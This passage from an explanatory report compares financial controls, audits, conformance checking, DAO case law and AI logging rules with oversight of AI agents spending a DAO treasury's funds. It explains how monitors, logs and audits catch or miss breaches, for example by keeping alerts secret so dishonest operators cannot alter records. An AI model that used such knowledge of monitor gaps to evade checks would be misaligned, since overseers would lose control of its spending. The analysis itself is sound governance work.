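
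The treasury should probably also copy the secrecy of these reports. US law generally treats suspicious activity reports as confidential. If the treasury's monitor published its alarms on the blockchain, a dishonest operator would know when to start altering its records.

### Audits of internal controls

An internal control is a procedure, such as requiring a second signature on large payments, that prevents or catches errors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

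The auditing standard AS 2201 separates testing a control's design from testing its operation. Suppose a manager is supposed to approve every purchase above 5,000 dollars. The auditor first considers whether this rule would prevent a bad purchase if everyone followed it, then tests whether they did. She may follow one purchase from the initial request to the accounts, questioning the people who handled it.

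An auditor who finds a flaw in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts has to report that the controls are ineffective. Her opinion carries no fine, but investors, lenders and regulators read it.

A treasury control can operate as designed and still fail because the design is flawed. A contract that applies the weekly cap to each address could run correctly for years and still let a supplier with two addresses exceed the cap. A random audit that compared payments with the contract's rules would find nothing wrong, so the DAO needs somebody to review the rules as well as the payments.

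At listed US companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, not the managers whose work the auditor will examine. The treasury DAO should likewise choose and pay its own auditors. The draft ERC-8004 validation registry instead leaves the choice to operators.

### Conformance checking

Conformance checking compares a log of events with a model of how a process should run. Companies apply it to records from their purchasing or claims software, usually after the work is finished.

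Suppose the members want every purchase to follow five steps, and an agent's log contains only four of them. Lining up the model and the log shows the gap:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Request | Offers | Approval | Payment | Delivery |
| Log | Request | Offers | (none) | Payment | Delivery |

Either nobody approved the purchase, or somebody approved it and the software failed to record the approval. The log alone cannot settle which.

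Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst developed a score for such deviations in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior* (2008). The checker moves markers through the model, a little like counters in a board game. Each step uses up the marker left by the step before it and leaves a new one for the next. If a step needs a marker that isn't there, the checker supplies one and counts it as missing. A marker that no step uses counts as remaining. The score, called fitness, is

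fitness = ½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced)

For the purchase above, the checker places one marker at the start and the four recorded steps produce four more, for a total of five. The steps consume four, and the checker removes one at the end, which also makes five. The payment step needs the marker that approval should have left, so one is missing. The marker waiting for the approval step remains. This gives

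½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.8

A complete purchase produces and consumes six markers and scores 1. If the auditor pools the purchase that was paid without a recorded approval with 99 complete ones, the totals of markers produced and consumed each rise to 599, and the score rises to 0.998. She could easily mistake that for a clean result, so the list of deviations is more useful to her than the score.

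A log can fit the model exactly, and so get a perfect score, even if an operator's employee approves every purchase without reading the offers. Agents may also reach a good result by a route the model doesn't include, so a strict model will flag harmless purchases.

### How the practices correspond

| Practice | What it covers | When | Who does it | Power | Counterpart in the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
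| Trading limits | Price, size and running totals of orders | Before an order reaches the exchange | The broker | Block orders and cut off customers | Gate |
| Money-laundering alerts | Unusual patterns of payments | Mostly afterwards | Bank software and employees | Report to the authorities | Monitor |
| Conformance checking | Missing or misplaced steps | Usually afterwards | Internal auditors or analysts | None of its own | Monitor that reads the trace |
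| Audit of controls | Design and operation of controls, partly by sampling | Yearly | Outside auditor | Publish an adverse opinion | Random audit |
| Investigation | Whether a suspicious case is a breach | After an alert or complaint | Regulators and police | Compel evidence and bring charges | Panel or jury |

The correspondence is weakest in the last row. American investigators can ask banks across the country whether they hold records on a suspect. GAO reports that FinCEN generally sends these requests every two weeks, and banks have 14 days to report matches. The treasury's jurors can ask the operator for its log and treat a refusal as a breach, but they have no power over the supplier, the model provider or the operator's bank, any of which might hold proof that the operator owns the winning firm.

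Regulators also start with an identifiable company. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the program and the trader or client behind every order, and US banks must appoint an individual to run daily compliance. According to ESMA, a firm that buys its trading program from someone else remains fully responsible for it. In the treasury, an operator's signed statement of responsibility could have the same effect if a court would enforce it.

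Professional judgement is also hard to replace. EU trading firms must retest a program after a material change and must decide what counts as material. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A hash can show that a file has changed but not whether the change is material, so somebody has to read the new version to tell a corrected spelling mistake from a new instruction to prefer one supplier.

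### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

In 2021, the company bZeroX handed control of its blockchain trading platform to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. One of the founders presented the transfer as protection against future regulation. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued the DAO in September 2022, alleging that it had offered leveraged trades without registering and had failed to check customers' identities. On the same day, the company and its two founders settled for $250,000.

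The DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the lawsuit, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick also ordered the CFTC to serve the two founders, who held tokens. In December 2022, he ruled that the DAO had received proper notice and could be sued under California law as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose but no company.

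Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment against it. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant statute, imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website offline.

The case shows that a DAO can lose a lawsuit even if it has no owner. It is weaker authority on what a DAO is, because no defendant contested the CFTC's account. The judgment was against the DAO and named no voter as a debtor, so it did not settle whether individual members have to pay. The CFTC had defined the DAO as an association of the token holders who voted, and one of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this could make people liable for taking part in any vote.

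A later ruling came closer to making a DAO's members liable. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another federal judge in California found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that some of its large investors were partners, who can be personally liable for a partnership's debts. The case was at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true.

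The treasury's members can reduce this uncertainty by adopting a legal form. Since July 2024, for instance, Wyoming has let DAOs with at least 100 members organise as a type of non-profit association. Such an association can sign contracts and appear in court, and its members are not liable merely because they belong to it. The DAO could then sue an operator for breaking clause D, but a supplier who thought the jury had been unfair could also sue the DAO.

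### AI laws on logs and outside audits

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, who put these systems on the market, and deployers, who use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

An amending law has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

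These duties probably would not apply to most treasury agents. The high-risk list does not include buying reports or, according to ESMA, algorithmic trading with AI, although the EU reviews the list every year. An agent that assigned work to contributors and rated their performance might count as high-risk, because the list includes some decisions about workers.

If the duties did apply, each operator would be the obvious deployer. The Act's definition also includes any "other body" that uses an AI system under its authority, which could conceivably cover a DAO. But the logging rule doesn't require hashes or a copy outside the operator's control, so an operator might still be able to edit a compliant log. Six months may also be too short for a dispute that goes to appeal, whereas RTS 6 requires high-frequency traders to keep their order records for five years.

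California has considered two approaches to outside checks on AI. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers could have cited it in their defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, another 2025 bill, would have required anyone carrying out an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first, and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

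Neither bill was written for a network without an owner, but the treasury DAO could still use such schemes by approving only models from certified developers or hiring only enrolled auditors.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could adapt existing identity and authorisation standards for software and AI agents. Like most NIST standards, the paper is not binding. It suits a company better than a DAO because a company has an administrator who can issue and withdraw an agent's credentials. In the treasury, the contract's list of accepted keys would have to control access instead.

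Credentials also leave out much of the information needed to apply a rule. Nashawaty (2026), in *AI governance shifts toward provable control*, interviewed Sudeep Goswami, whose company, Traefik Labs, sells software in this area. Goswami argued that an agent's credentials cannot show whether it may take a particular action in a particular context, and that an agent that delegates a task should pass on less authority than it has. For example, a treasury agent with a 10,000-token limit might let a second agent spend up to 500 tokens on one report. A smart contract could enforce the 500-token limit if the second agent had its own key.

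### When a checker needs to see the computation

Governments that want to regulate AI by treaty face a similar problem, because no country can inspect everything another does. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines five families of possible agreements. Some resemble older agreements on sensitive information and dual-use goods, and the report considers them about as easy to verify.

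Other agreements are harder to verify. Checking that a company follows AI regulations may require access to the details of its computations, including the data and code. An inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

The researchers, who describe themselves as cautious optimists, expect hardware and cryptography to help, since both can support claims about data without revealing it. They say this already works on a limited scale for low-sensitivity computations, using the confidential computing features of recent NVIDIA chips. They think a scalable system for the most sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort and require much better data centre security.

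The treasury's offers and instructions are much less sensitive than state secrets, so today's methods may protect them well enough. The finding about content still applies, because knowing how much computing an operator used, or which chips it had, would reveal nothing about compliance with clause D. A checker needs the offers, the instructions and the agent's choice, either directly or through a program trusted to read them.

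### Could ledgers and proofs replace periodic audits?

Some proposals would hand supervision to the network. PYMNTS's *How Can We Best Monitor AI Agents?* (2025) summarises a paper that criticises centralised AI supervision as opaque, biased and vulnerable, and suggests using a DAO with smart contracts to monitor agents' transactions instead. ETHOS had a similar aim.

There is a good argument for automated compliance checks where the rule is arithmetic. Auditors take samples because testing every transaction by hand would cost too much, but a contract can check every payment. Auditors also check that a company's records match its bank's, whereas the treasury's payments have only one authoritative record.

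Audit practice already allows for part of the change. Under AS 2201, an auditor who has tested an automated control can rely on that result in later years without repeating the full test, but only if she verifies that the program is the same and that the company's controls over changes, access and operations still work. At most companies, that means examining how staff update software. With a smart contract, anyone can compare the code with the version she tested. If nobody can upgrade the contract, retesting clause A every year would add very little.

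The opposing view is that ledgers and proofs only give auditors better evidence, and Clause D supports it. The closest equivalent in ordinary auditing is a related-party transaction, such as a company's purchase from a firm its director owns. Auditors look for these by questioning managers, reading contracts and meeting minutes, and checking for deals on unusual terms. A blockchain record of the payment would save them some work, but a director who wanted to hide his stake in the firm would not have recorded it on the blockchain.

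An auditor also accepts responsibility for her opinion by signing it under her firm's name. If she was careless, a regulator can bar her and investors may be able to sue. In contrast, if a valid proof rests on a false price, the DAO has nobody to hold to account unless someone vouched for the price.

The case for replacing audits is convincing for the operation of clauses A and B, but much weaker for clause D or for the design of any clause. Clause C falls in between, because attestations can replace many inspections but somebody still has to examine the approved programs and the list of trusted machines. The treasury's auditor could stop sampling payments for breaches of the limits and instead examine purchases from connected firms, who controls the suppliers' addresses, and any changes to the contract since her last visit.
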